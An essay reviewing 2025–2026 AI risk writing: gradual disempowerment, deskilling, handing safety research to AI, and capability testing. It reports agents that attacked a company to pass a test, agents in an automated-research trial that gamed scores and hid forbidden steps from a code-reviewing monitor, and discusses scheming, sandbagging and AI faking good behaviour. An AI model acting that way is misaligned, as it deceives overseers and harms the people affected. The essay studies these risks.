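Ajeya Cotra, another investigator, takes a more alarming view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). She feels the incident is more than halfway from the cheating that researchers knew about six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She thinks the agents could easily have hidden their activity from people if they had tried. Future groups of agents might do so, and she therefore fears this could be the last clear warning. One reader suggests a simpler explanation, that the agents were trying very hard to complete their task and found cheating useful.

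The simpler explanation fits most of what the investigators found, but it is only somewhat reassuring. An AI that will attack a company to pass a test could do serious harm in pursuit of an equally ordinary goal. But it would be less likely than a schemer to wait for a chance to take over.

The incident is weak evidence about TED-AI because the agents were far below that threshold and the test was unusual. The agents had to break into software, and many of the tasks were impossible by mistake, so they could pass those only by cheating. An AI that could solve every task honestly would have less reason to cheat, although people would presumably give it harder tasks.

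METR and Redwood examined only about a week of activity and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. They didn't investigate how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents they studied would have done worse things in other circumstances.

People who expect gradual change can point out that the failure was visible, killed nobody and led OpenAI to pause some of its training. But the investigators could study the agents' motives largely because the agents wrote down their reasoning and made little effort to hide it from people, and a scheming TED-AI would have good reason to conceal its own.

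## What people lose when their expertise is no longer needed

Even without hidden aims, AI could take away people's influence by doing their work so well and cheaply that nobody needs them to do it. Grey and Segerie call such risks systemic in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), because the risks come from how AI fits into society as a whole and no single system has to behave badly. One of their examples is "enfeeblement", in which people come to depend on AI for thinking they used to do themselves.

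### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments and companies serve people reasonably well both because people deliberately influence them, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and because these institutions need people's work. A government whose citizens starve or leave collects less tax and can't fill its army, and a company that mistreats its engineers loses them. It's easy to overlook how much this need protects people, because every society so far has depended on their work.

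If AI does the work, people lose some of the protection that comes from being needed. They may also have less influence as voters and buyers, since governments would have less reason to fear them and people without wages have less to spend. AI would also make institutions better at harmful things they already have an incentive to do, such as keeping people on their phones. Problems in one area could spread to others. For example, a company that has replaced its workers could spend the savings on lobbying for laws that raise its profits further. Kulveit and colleagues think people could end up unable to influence anything important, or even to feed themselves.

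The closest existing parallel is a rentier state, which gets most of its income from a resource such as oil and so depends less on its citizens' work. *Position* (2026), a proposal for taxing AI, cites Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and says most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is badly wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent a great deal of oil money on their citizens. But those citizens have little say in how they are ruled, so the two countries are better evidence that people can lose influence than that they will fall into poverty.

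Norway also has a lot of oil and has remained a democracy, probably in part because it was one long before it found the oil. This fits the proposal's main recommendation to pass the tax while governments still have a reason to care what workers want.

### Voting, ownership and law

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, argues that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. The treatment of pensioners gives this some support, since most no longer work, yet many democracies treat them generously because they vote. But workers also have a reason to support pensioners, because they expect to grow old themselves, and the police and soldiers who uphold election results are human. Nobody has tested whether voting would still give people power if almost no voter's work mattered.

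People could also live off what they own. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, points out that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of companies, land and other property. Those owners could have AI invest for them. If AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax those wages at more than 50 percent and give the money to humans.

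Investment income would protect people who already own a lot. Someone who earns $60,000 a year and has $20,000 in savings would need a 300 percent annual return to replace her wages. Without tax-funded payments from the state, she would be in serious trouble. She would also depend more on the government to protect her property, because she could no longer go back to work if she lost it.

Kulveit and colleagues worry that people could be unable to afford necessities if AI companies compete with them for land and energy. This could happen even if incomes rise. If someone's income doubled but the competition made food and housing four times as expensive, they could buy only half as much of both as before.

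Laws could require people to take part in important decisions. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) predicts that law will be a key way to protect human participation from competitive pressure to replace people. But a law can protect a role without protecting its influence. Bills passed by the British Parliament still need the monarch's approval to become law, but no monarch has refused since 1708. A human director who has to sign hundreds of AI decisions a day might have similarly little influence over them.

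The monarchy is a poor precedent for a quiet loss of power, however. One English king was executed and another was deposed before their successors accepted a mostly ceremonial role. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes a similar objection to gradual scenarios in general. He says they include feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would slow it, such as protest and political conflict. People might react long before AI takes their jobs, just as depositors can ruin a sound bank because they expect it to fail. Jedlička calls a social upheaval caused by people expecting advanced AI a "social singularity".

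His objection is a reason to think people are less likely to lose power gradually and without conflict. It doesn't settle who would win the conflict, and people who wait until AI can replace them will have lost the option of going on strike.

### AI that serves its users

People might gain influence if each had an AI that knew and defended their interests. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* suggests that AI representatives could take part in lawmaking for people who lack the time or knowledge to do it themselves. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) applies the same idea to small investors. Few of them vote at company meetings, so an AI that voted according to their preferences could increase their influence. The paper also warns that people may gradually stop checking or understanding what their representatives do.

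Kulveit and colleagues likewise list AI delegates as a possible remedy. Delegates seem most useful where people have a right they don't use, such as a shareholder's vote. They are less useful to someone with no shares, no job and a government that ignores her, because she would have little to bargain with even if her AI explained her situation very well.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes a stronger case that the people at the top could keep control. Political leaders and heads of AI companies could ask truthful AI assistants whether they were about to lose control, and these leaders are few enough to coordinate a response. The notes therefore offer the guess that all humans losing power, even though AI reliably does what people want, is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Competition could still push leaders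 to ignore the warnings, as it already pushes companies to release AI faster than some of their own staff would like.

The figure of ten is only a guess, but the distinction is good. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is much more convincing about people who depend on wages than about those who own the AI.

### Comparative advantage

Economists have a standard reason to expect that people will still have work even if AI is better at everything. It is called comparative advantage. Suppose one copy of an AI and a worker named Maria can do the following in an hour:

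| | Contracts drafted | Events planned |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 20 | 10 |
| Maria | 1 | 2 |

The AI is better than Maria at both planning events and drafting contracts. But it gives up two contracts for every event it plans, while Maria gives up only half a contract. If she spends an hour planning two events, she saves the AI 12 minutes, in which it can draft four more contracts. More work gets done with Maria than without her, which is a reason to employ her.

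Nobody should pay Maria more for her two events than it would cost to have the AI do the same work. If an hour of the AI's time costs $100, she can earn at most $20 an hour. If the price falls to $10, she can earn at most $2, even though she is as good at her job as ever. If heavy demand for computing raises the price to $1,000, she could earn as much as $200.

The example also leaves out the time the AI spends working with Maria. If it needs 15 minutes to explain each hour's work to her and check it, employing her takes more of its time than she saves. Her wage can also be too low to live on. Horses probably remained relatively good at some farm jobs after tractors arrived, but farmers got rid of most of them because their work was no longer worth the cost of keeping them.

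Comparative advantage gives Maria little income and even less influence. If she went on strike, her employer would lose only 12 minutes of computing time for each hour she didn't work.

People may do better in work where customers want a human. Many believers would refuse confession to a machine, however wise its advice. Physical work may also last longer, so plumbers could be in great demand while lawyers looked for jobs, though plumbers would face more competition if many lawyers retrained. METR calls the effect of AGI on wages and employment contested, and says it depends crucially on whether demand for human labour can survive an abundant supply of AI workers.

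### When the last gap closes

AI's uneven ability can keep people employed for a while, and even make them more valuable. Suppose designing a machine part takes an engineer ten hours, so a firm's 100 engineers finish 400 designs in a 40-hour week. AI then learns to do nine of the ten hours' work. The same engineers could now finish 4,000 designs a week. If lower prices raise demand to 5,000, the firm needs 125 engineers and might have to raise wages to hire the other 25.

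Then AI learns to do the last hour of work, and the firm no longer needs human workers. Employment in the industry would have grown until shortly before it collapsed. Kulveit and colleagues include a similar projection for wages, which rise at first as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them.

Morris and colleagues suggest the same difference as a hypothesis, which they haven't tested. Very uneven AI may complement human workers, who keep an advantage wherever it is weak. More even AI may have little effect on jobs until it becomes the better choice on cost and performance, and then replace people rapidly and wholesale. They also expect exceptions, since an uneven system could replace people early in a field that needs only its strengths.

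The whole economy would probably change less abruptly than any one occupation, because AI will acquire the last abilities it needs for accounting and for mechanical engineering at different times. Employers also take time to reorganize, and some will keep people out of loyalty or because a union insists. The danger is greatest if many occupations depend on the same ability that AI still lacks, such as learning on the job, because a single advance could then threaten all of them at once.

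Workers have the most bargaining power while AI still depends on their work. But that may also be when their wages are rising, and few people demand protection from a technology that is making them richer. This weakens another reply in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, that people can deal with the problem as it emerges because it emerges slowly.

### Losing the skill to notice mistakes

People who stop doing a job gradually forget how to do it, and they may stop noticing when AI does it badly.

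The clearest measurement comes from colonoscopies, in which doctors look for growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to point out such growths. It compared 1,443 colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI, some in the three months before the clinics introduced it and the rest in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one such growth fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent.

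That is a large drop for experienced doctors in so short a time. But the study was observational, so something else may explain it, such as a change in the doctors' workload or the mix of patients. Patients would be worse off when the AI wasn't working, but the study doesn't show that they were worse off overall, because AI may find more growths than the doctors would have found alone.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) found a similar problem among people who were still learning. In this randomized experiment, 52 programmers, mostly junior ones, completed tasks with a software library they didn't know, and half could use an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, without AI, that half averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill they would need to supervise the AI. Those who asked the assistant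 for explanations tended to do better than those who let it write everything. The experiment was small and measured what people learned in about an hour, so it can't show how good they would be after a year.

Neither study involved AI that outperforms experts. With such AI, employers would have even less reason to let people practise. Kulveit and colleagues expect investment in human skills to fall as those skills lose economic value. A law firm that gives all its routine contracts to AI saves money immediately, but in fifteen years it may have no senior lawyers, because no junior lawyers learned by doing that work.

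Losing expertise is more dangerous when an AI's abilities are uneven. Morris and colleagues warn that people who see an AI's best work may overestimate how well it does at its weakest tasks. It is also hard to keep checking for rare mistakes. If an AI makes one serious error in every 10,000 documents and a reviewer spends ten minutes on each document, she will work nearly 1,700 hours, on average, for each error she could catch. By the time one appears, she may be out of practice or no longer reading closely.

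Employers can slow the decline by mixing old cases that contain known mistakes into the reviewer's work, or by having her do some of it without AI. Airline pilots practise emergencies in simulators for the same reason. Such practice would help people catch mistakes that experts know how to recognize, but it wouldn't help much with a new kind of mistake in work beyond any expert's ability.

People may also keep skills they don't need because they enjoy them. Millions still play chess, though they have no hope of beating the best programs. Grey and Segerie warn that people could be safe and comfortable but lose their sense of purpose because AI does everything meaningful better. Chess suggests that being outperformed doesn't have to make an activity pointless. But most people who play chess don't do it for a living, and a surgeon might find it harder to enjoy operating if her patients were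 safer without her.

### Staff who might have refused

Rulers and company owners depend on other people to carry out their orders, and those people may refuse or tell a newspaper. In August 1991, leaders of a coup in Moscow wanted an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament building. The unit refused, and the coup soon collapsed.

Suppose an illegal plan needs 1,000 people to cooperate, and each has a 1 percent chance of exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody exposes it is about 1 in 23,000. If AI does most of the work and the plan needs only ten people, that chance rises to about 90 percent. Kulveit and colleagues make this point about security forces, whose members can refuse to act against their fellow citizens. Replacing them with AI would remove that check on the state.

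This can happen even if the AI works as intended. An AI that does exactly what its owner wants is more dangerous here than one that sometimes misunderstands. Developers could train it to refuse illegal orders, which might work better than relying on soldiers, who have often obeyed terrible ones. But whoever controls the training could remove this safeguard from the whole force at once.

Power could also become concentrated without a coup. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes how markets and politics could gradually leave most people behind while business executives, officials and the owners of capital keep their influence. The author considers a coup more worrying because it would concentrate power further. Gradual concentration might be harder to resist, though, because it could happen without anyone breaking the law.

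### How long people and AI might work together

Toner thinks human-AI teams may matter for "quite a long time", with people making up for the AI's weaknesses. She calls this view tentative. If she is right, institutions will keep needing people, and the pressure to consider what people want, which Kulveit and colleagues fear losing, will last longer. For example, a government that needs human engineers to correct its AI can't safely ignore what those engineers want.

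One reason to expect such teams is that much remote work depends on relationships. Toner doubts that an AI that chats well with one person will soon match an experienced executive at running a video call among people with conflicting interests, or at building trust with a supplier over several years. She also doubts that companies will simply swap AI in for workers. She expects organizations that redesign their work around AI, many of them new, to have an advantage, and this could change who holds power even if plenty of people keep their jobs.

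For some years after computers overtook the world chess champion, a strong player working with a program could still play better than the program alone. Today's best programs gain almost nothing from human help. Teams of humans and AI could remain useful much longer in medicine or diplomacy because, unlike in chess, the rules can change and people have to trust whoever does the work.

Toner also suggests that people may stay in positions of power while relying more and more on AI advisers, which could change the decisions they make. A minister with an excellent AI adviser may govern better than one without, and she keeps the authority to reject its advice. That authority is more than a formality if she sometimes uses it for good reasons. To do that, she needs people around her who still know the subject, and they will have to learn it in jobs that AI could already do more cheaply.

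## Handing safety research and strategy to AI

Deference means letting AI systems do virtually all safety research, successor development and strategic decision-making. An AI company might give up even the power to reject its AI's advice about research, because the AI could work too fast for people to follow and competitors might not wait. Greenblatt published a plan for deference in a Redwood Research essay in February 2026. He would much prefer to give people more time to work on safety, but if that isn't possible, he thinks the best remaining strategy is probably to defer to AI that is barely capable enough for the job.

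### What people would hand over

Under the plan, AI would build its own successors, make sure they were safe, and decide how quickly to make them more capable. It would also handle dangers from outside the company, such as a rival's misaligned AI or terrorists with a biological weapon. Greenblatt imagines thousands to hundreds of thousands of copies working for months, each at perhaps 50 times human speed. At that speed, one copy would do more than 12 years of human work in three months.

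People would keep the long-run decisions that depend on values, such as how to govern the Earth. For this to work, the AI has to be corrigible, meaning that it obeys a chosen group of people, is honest with them, lets them change its instructions or shut it down, and doesn't manipulate them. The essay leaves open who belongs to this group. That is a large gap, since the group would command more skilled labour than any government has ever had.

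The handover could start with only some of the work. For example, people could keep making the strategic decisions while AI ran all the experiments. Greenblatt expects this to become too slow eventually, because the AI would keep having to wait for people to catch up.

He assumes that developers have already dealt with scheming by other means, along with anything else that would make their tests badly misleading. This assumption sets aside a lot, since he thinks most of the remaining risk for a careful developer with months to prepare would come from scheming. If companies follow the path they seem likely to take by default, he expects somewhat more of the risk to come from AI that isn't scheming but lacks the judgement, skill or motivation to do the work well. His plan mainly addresses the risk from this kind of AI.

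### Why hand over early

Greenblatt would defer first to AI that is about as smart as top human experts but much faster, which is close to his original picture of a TED-AI. He expects smarter systems to be more likely to scheme undetected, and harder to oversee even if they don't scheme. A weaker system would also do less damage if stolen.

A smarter AI might finish the safety work sooner, but he doubts that this would help much, because people need months to prepare for the handover. Suppose they need four months, and the AI then has to do work that would take humans a year. At 20 times human speed, the work would take about two and a half weeks, and at 500 times, less than a day. The faster AI would save only about two and a half weeks on a project of over four months.

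The argument is weaker if the AI has more to do. Ten years' worth of work would take the slower system six months and the faster one about a week. Greenblatt replies that the slower system could itself study whether to hand over to a faster one, and could do so for longer than people could.

He also worries that because handing over decisions sounds more frightening to companies than training a smarter model, a company might put off the handover and keep making its AI more capable. He thinks this could easily be more dangerous than the handover.

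Uneven ability makes it harder to hand safety research and strategy to AI while its other abilities are still at a safe level. If good judgement is one of the last skills AI acquires, a system with barely enough judgement for this work could already be vastly superhuman at breaking into computers. Greenblatt says he has no particular solution to this. The problem would be worse if handing over this work required AI that learns from limited experience as efficiently as the best human experts. Such an AI could study far more material than a person sees in a lifetime, and might soon be far beyond people in most fields. Greenblatt guesses that such efficient learning isn't required, but he isn't confident.

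### The basin of good deference

The first AI to take over safety research and strategy wouldn't have to be perfect if it could make its successors more trustworthy than itself. Greenblatt calls this condition the "basin of good deference". Just as a ball anywhere inside a basin rolls towards the bottom, an AI that starts out good enough would lead to better and better ones. It would have to want its successors to be safe, and it would need enough skill and wisdom to make them so.

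A simple model shows how much depends on whether AI is inside the basin:

Flaws in the next generation = r × flaws in this one + new flaws

Here r is the number of flaws the next generation inherits for each flaw in this one. Suppose the first AI has 100 flaws and each round of training adds ten new ones. If every generation removes half of the flaws it would have passed on, r is 0.5, and the number of flaws falls to 60, then 40, then 30, and eventually settles at 20. But if flawed AI does flawed safety work, so that r is 1.2, the number rises to 130 in the next generation and to nearly 900 after ten generations.

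In reality, r would probably depend on the starting point. An AI with a few flaws might notice and repair most of them, while one with many might not recognize them as flaws. Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like the basin exists, but says it's unclear how it works or how hard it is to enter. His baseline target is AI that would manage the situation as acceptably as a group of relatively virtuous human safety researchers, though he admits that nobody really knows what level would be enough.

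### How much lead a developer needs

Making each new generation of AI trustworthy takes effort that a less careful competitor could put into making its AI more capable. Greenblatt calls this extra effort a tax and measures it as a share of the effort that goes into capability. A higher tax means a developer needs a larger lead over its rivals.

Suppose it takes six months of capability work to get from the first AI that people could defer to to one strong enough to handle the outside dangers. If safety work adds 50 percent to that time, a careful developer needs nine months. A rival working equally fast but skipping the safety work would need six, so the careful developer needs a three-month lead.

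Greenblatt thinks the tax could be negligible, or safety could take ten times as much effort as capability. In the example, the tenfold case would require a five-year lead, which no AI company has. He expects the tax to fall over time, because safety research probably gains more from extra thinking and less from extra computing power than capability research does.

The AI could also lengthen its developer's lead after the handover. It might persuade governments to slow down, or publish safety methods that rivals could use. Greenblatt mentions sabotaging foreign adversaries as another way to gain time, though this could provoke the kind of conflict the AI is supposed to prevent.

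He gives the AI "a pretty high chance (>90%?)" of managing the risks after a good start, with a lead of perhaps one month. This estimate applies only after a good start, so it isn't the chance that the whole plan succeeds. If a developer had a 50 percent chance of a good start and a 90 percent chance of success after one, and a bad start always ended in disaster, the overall chance of success would be 45 percent.

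A rushed handover would be less likely to start well, and Greenblatt warns that it "poses huge risks". He would still consider one if the alternative looked worse, for example if a reckless competitor was about to overtake. He thinks it could even make sense to defer to AI that was probably scheming if there was very little time left.

A company could also fail to benefit from AI with sound judgement. The AI might tell the staff that their employer was being reckless, which would give the company a reason to train that judgement out of it. Or it might recommend slowing down, and the company might refuse. Greenblatt imagines a leader who would rather have a 90 percent chance of building superintelligence, with a 30 percent risk of AI takeover, than a 20 percent chance of building it safely.

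### Testing judgement

People would need to know whether an AI had good judgement before they deferred to it, but much of the work they wanted it to do would be hard to check. Greenblatt suggests testing it on similar work that people can check. For example, developers could remove string theory from an AI's training data and see whether it made sensible progress from an early stage of the field. They could also ask it to reproduce completed but unpublished research.

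Another test would show whether the AI's good behaviour depends on careful review during training. Developers could train one version with reviewers who spend an hour on each task and another with reviewers who spend a week, then have the best available experts judge both. If the first version did almost as well as the second, its training probably hadn't taught it to exploit what hurried reviewers miss. That would give some reason to trust the same training method on tasks that are too hard for any reviewer to judge well.

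Developers can run long tests because the AI works so fast. If the AI would have ten months to work after the handover, a two-month trial at 50 times human speed would cover more than eight years of human work. But people might then need years to find out whether the work was any good. Greenblatt considers this the main difficulty and expects the testing to be "a huge mess" if developers have only a few months for it.

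It's also hard to say what counts as good judgement, because leading experts disagree about nearly every important question in AI safety. Greenblatt still thinks an AI's judgement would probably be good enough if it matched that of any of four people he names, including Nate Soares, who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. He thinks poorer judgement within this range might make the work several times slower without greatly increasing the risk. But slower work uses up the developer's lead. If safety research took five times as long, the three months in the earlier example would become 15.

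AI might eventually have better judgement than human experts. Developers can train it on forecasting questions with known answers, so that it learns how much to change its mind when it gets new evidence. They can also give copies of an AI different habits of reasoning, show them only what people knew in some past year, and see which copies predict later events best. Nobody can run that experiment on human experts, because they already know what happened.

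When it's unclear which habits are best, Greenblatt would combine several. Experts rarely do this. A researcher who thinks AI companies are reckless doesn't usually spend half her week helping them, even if other thoughtful people disagree with her. An AI that learned judgement from such experts might also learn to ignore people who disagree.

### Bringing the necessary abilities forward

The abilities AI needs before people can hand it safety research and strategy could easily be among the last it develops. They include research on confusing conceptual questions, long-term strategy, and sound judgement where no feedback is available. AI is likely to lag at this work because the results are hard to check. Companies also have little commercial reason to fix this quickly, since customers soon complain about broken code but are unlikely to leave over a poor choice of long-term research direction.

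Greenblatt therefore proposes deliberately shaping what AI is good at. Developers could train AI on forecasting and on games that require decisions under great uncertainty, then measure which kinds of practice improve its conceptual research. They could also pay experts to produce large amounts of training material, even at the last minute. Pushing AI far beyond human level in a few areas may also help. An AI that was extraordinarily good at mathematical proofs might speed up some safety research without being much more dangerous.

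The purpose is for AI to become able to do all the safety work earlier, relative to when it gains the most dangerous abilities. Suppose AI will be able to break into almost any computer network in January 2028 but won't be able to take over safety research until January 2029. Training that brought the second date forward by eight months would cut the dangerous period between them from twelve months to four. If it brought both dates forward by eight months, the period would start sooner and still last twelve months.

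This is why Greenblatt is wary of improving AI's general abilities for the sake of safety. For instance, he wouldn't try to make AI better at running huge projects ahead of time. Deference requires that skill, but the same skill would speed up capability research. He also wants people to decide which abilities to improve until AI can decide better than they can, since an AI with poor judgement would be badly suited to redesigning its own judgement.

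Toner similarly argues for pushing defensive uses of AI as hard as possible now, including safety research and protection against cyberattacks and biological weapons. People could wait for better models if all of AI's abilities improved together, but uneven progress could leave these uses far behind the harmful ones. She hopes that pushing them now will help them end up among AI's strengths.

Her argument works best for defensive skills that are of little use to attackers. An AI better at designing air filters or running vaccine trials mostly helps the defender, while one better at finding software flaws helps whoever uses it first.

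### Two trials of automated research

AI can already do some safety research on its own. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study partly from Anthropic, tested whether agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 could reduce ten known faults in small language models. The faults included lying under pressure, agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs, and obeying instructions hidden in a document.

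Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried each one for about half an hour on a single chip, and posted their results where the others could see them. Several tests measured each fault, and the score for a test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

Share = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

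A method that raised a model from 60 to 80 out of 100 would get 0.5. The researchers combined the test scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies the shares together before taking a root. If a method brought no improvement on one test, its overall score was zero. They also rejected methods that clearly made the model worse at general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions.

The best methods substantially reduced all ten faults. For every fault, the top-ranked method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

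For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of work. Starting the agents with a researcher's idea didn't improve their results.

The contest was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers had to submit an idea without seeing how it performed, while the agents could learn from each failure, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. But being able to make that many attempts is a real advantage of AI. A full run of five agents cost at most $960, at about $4 an hour for each agent and not counting the chips, while one researcher's eight hours cost $1,200.

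The researchers also excluded 2.4 percent of 1,601 runs because the agents cheated. Some resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, and others hid a forbidden step from the program that reviewed their code. The true rate could be higher, since this figure includes only the cheating that monitoring detected.

The agents did much worse when they had to decide for themselves what good research looked like. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent, also running on Opus 4.8. The agents had six days, $3,000 for model use, and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission. Toner was one of the many researchers involved in the study.

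The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the original authors rejected both of their papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with sensible ideas, close to those in the original papers, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented the failures as important findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the money unspent.

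In this case, AI could recognize poor research but couldn't work out how to fix it. The agents asked other AI systems to review drafts of their papers. In dozens of rounds, these reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they pointed out many of the problems that the human reviewers later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats to their drafts rather than changing direction.

Two papers are too few to show how often AI would fail at such work. The reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions, and they might have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw nearly all the same failures. Newer models may do better, and the researchers plan to test some of them on more papers.

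The two trials fit Greenblatt's worry about which abilities will lag. Agents made fast progress when a program scored their work, but they made poor decisions when they had no feedback on whether their approach was working. An AI in charge of safety would spend much of its time without such feedback.

### Starting with research that people can check

In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith calls automated alignment research, in which AI studies how to give AI the aims people intend, the most important use of AI for safety. In a 2025 essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, he suggests it could help to start with research that people can evaluate through experiments or formal proofs. AI could do a huge amount of this work, and the results would help people automate the conceptual research safely.

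For example, AI might run thousands of experiments on when a weaker judge can tell which of two stronger debaters is right. People could check those experiments because the debates would be about questions with known answers. They could then use the results to decide how far to trust AI's arguments about questions without known answers. Carlsmith thinks there is a real chance this could work, though he sees many ways it could fail.

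Work by Chen and colleagues suggests that his first step is already feasible for some problems. Neither trial tested the second step, in which success at checkable research makes it safer to automate the rest.

One reader of *Can we safely automate alignment research* suspects that capability research may be easier to automate than alignment research, however hard people work on alignment. Developers can eventually tell from revenue and chip production whether capability research has succeeded, but alignment research depends on human judgment, which may be wrong. Capability researchers can also try again after almost any failure. If the reader is right, each improvement in automated research will widen the gap between what AI can do and what people know about its safety, unless developers deliberately devote much more of that research to safety.

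### Passing the buck

In 2025, the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer made a proposal similar to Greenblatt's and called it "passing the buck" to AI. He argues that human researchers should work out how to replace themselves safely with AI, and leave it to the AI to work out how to make superintelligence safe. If AI worked ten times as fast as people, it could do five years of human work in six months.

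Clymer asks whether AI would be at least as capable and trustworthy as the people it replaced, which is a lower standard than absolute safety. Those people can leak secrets, make mistakes or lose track of what is going on. If agents completed 10,000 research tasks a day, a team that spent one minute on each would need about 167 hours of reading a day, so even if people still had to approve the work, their approval might mean very little.

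Clymer and Greenblatt disagree somewhat about what is hard. Clymer expects it to be fairly straightforward to test whether AI is as capable as human researchers, and much harder to show that it isn't faking good behaviour. Greenblatt gives more weight to the danger that an honest AI will do the work badly. One reader of Clymer's proposal illustrates that danger with a kind, well-behaved musician who is put in charge of the economy and ruins it. The musician's everyday kindness was sincere, but it didn't give him the skills for the job.

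Clymer also proposes protections that might work even if AI isn't aligned. Developers could have AI systems monitor one another so that none could misbehave without the cooperation of many others. He compares these systems to the subjects of Nicolae Ceaușescu, who ruled Romania for years even though most of the army and senior officials hated him, because they struggled to coordinate against him. But such an arrangement can fail quickly. Ceaușescu lost power within about a week once protests spread in December 1989, and copies of the same AI might act together even more easily than Romanians did.

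### Does the plan assume what it has to prove?

Yudkowsky's objection to Clymer's proposal is that people who can't tell good safety arguments from bad ones can't train an AI to produce good ones. He imagines a foundation that is wrong about when AGI will arrive and holds an essay contest to find out what it has missed. The judges keep giving the prize to essays that reassure them. An AI trained on their decisions would learn to write reassuring essays, and the foundation would be no closer to discovering its mistake.

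Clymer replied that developers should train AI to improve its views the way careful people do when they have more time and evidence, rather than to repeat the developers' conclusions. An AI that could faithfully do three months of a good researcher's work would help build one that could do six months of it, and so on. After six doublings, an AI could do 16 years of that work. He thinks each AI would have a good chance of noticing if its successor had gone wrong, because each step is small.

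Small errors could still compound. If each doubling had a 95 percent chance of preserving good judgement, it would survive all six only 74 percent of the time. The AI would have to correct mistakes as it went along, as Greenblatt's basin also requires.

People also have to judge the first AI in the chain, and Yudkowsky's objection is hardest to answer there. Clymer and Greenblatt both rely on people recognizing good reasoning when they can't check its conclusion. People can do this to some extent. For example, a doctor who doesn't know what is wrong with a patient may still notice that a colleague has ignored a test result. Testing the AI on forecasts and unpublished research would provide further evidence, because the answers exist and the AI doesn't know them. But developers would still have to assume that an AI with good judgement on these tests also has good judgement on questions whose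 answers people can't check.

If it doesn't carry over, they may not find out in time. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that automated research could produce a convincing but catastrophically wrong safety assessment even if no AI was scheming. Twenty studies that all found a new model safe would look like overwhelming evidence, even if they all shared a hidden flaw in their method.

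*Preparing for Automated Alignment* adds that early successes could make people complacent. A company will probably start by giving AI problems with good tests, like the ten faults in Chen and colleagues' study, and the AI will probably solve many of them. That record would show that the AI was good at problems with tests, but a company in a hurry could easily take it as evidence that the AI was ready for problems without good tests.

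## Tests, limits and slowdowns before the threshold

Companies would have less reason to hand safety research to AI in a hurry if they had better tests, AI that was easier to supervise, or more time. Any of these would let people stay in charge for longer.

### Peaks and the floor

The leading AI companies have published policies on which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the tests should bring out a model's full ability, and companies typically run them during training as well as before and after release. The policies also set conditions for halting development if a company can't manage the risk.

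OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a typical example. OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. A model at the "High" level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, so OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A "Critical" model could open new routes to severe harm, so it needs safeguards during development too. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity.

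This approach gives warning only of abilities on the list. OpenAI leaves persuasion off the list and relies instead on rules about how its models behave and how people may use them. OpenAI was still working out how to test for sandbagging when it published the framework.

Such policies test for peaks. Morris and colleagues would also track the capability floor. They expect new dangerous peaks to become more likely as the floor rises, and they think a model probably needs some minimum of memory or planning before a peak in mathematics, say, can have much effect on the world. Suppose two models get the same score on a virology test, but one loses track of its plan after an hour while the other can order supplies, keep records and recover from a failed experiment. The second is far more dangerous, but the virology test doesn't measure the abilities that make it so.

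An AI's floor, meaning its weakest ability, is harder to measure than a peak. Evaluators can find a peak by testing for one known danger, but the weakest ability may be one that nobody thought to test, so they will tend to overestimate the floor. This error makes them too cautious when they are judging whether an AI could carry out a complicated attack, and too confident when they are deciding whether to trust it with a hospital.

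### Where tests run out

METR calls time horizons above 16 hours unreliable because only 5 of its 228 tasks take skilled people that long. If a model completed all five, its true success rate on such tasks could be as low as 55 percent, because a model with that rate would complete all five about one time in 20. If it completed three, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 95 percent.

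Adding longer tasks to the tests is slow and expensive. Timing one skilled person on a 2,000-hour task takes a working year. If AI time horizons double every four months, as some recent estimates suggest, they will grow eightfold in that year. Beyond the TED-AI threshold, people will also give AI tasks that no human can complete, so there will be no human completion time to measure.

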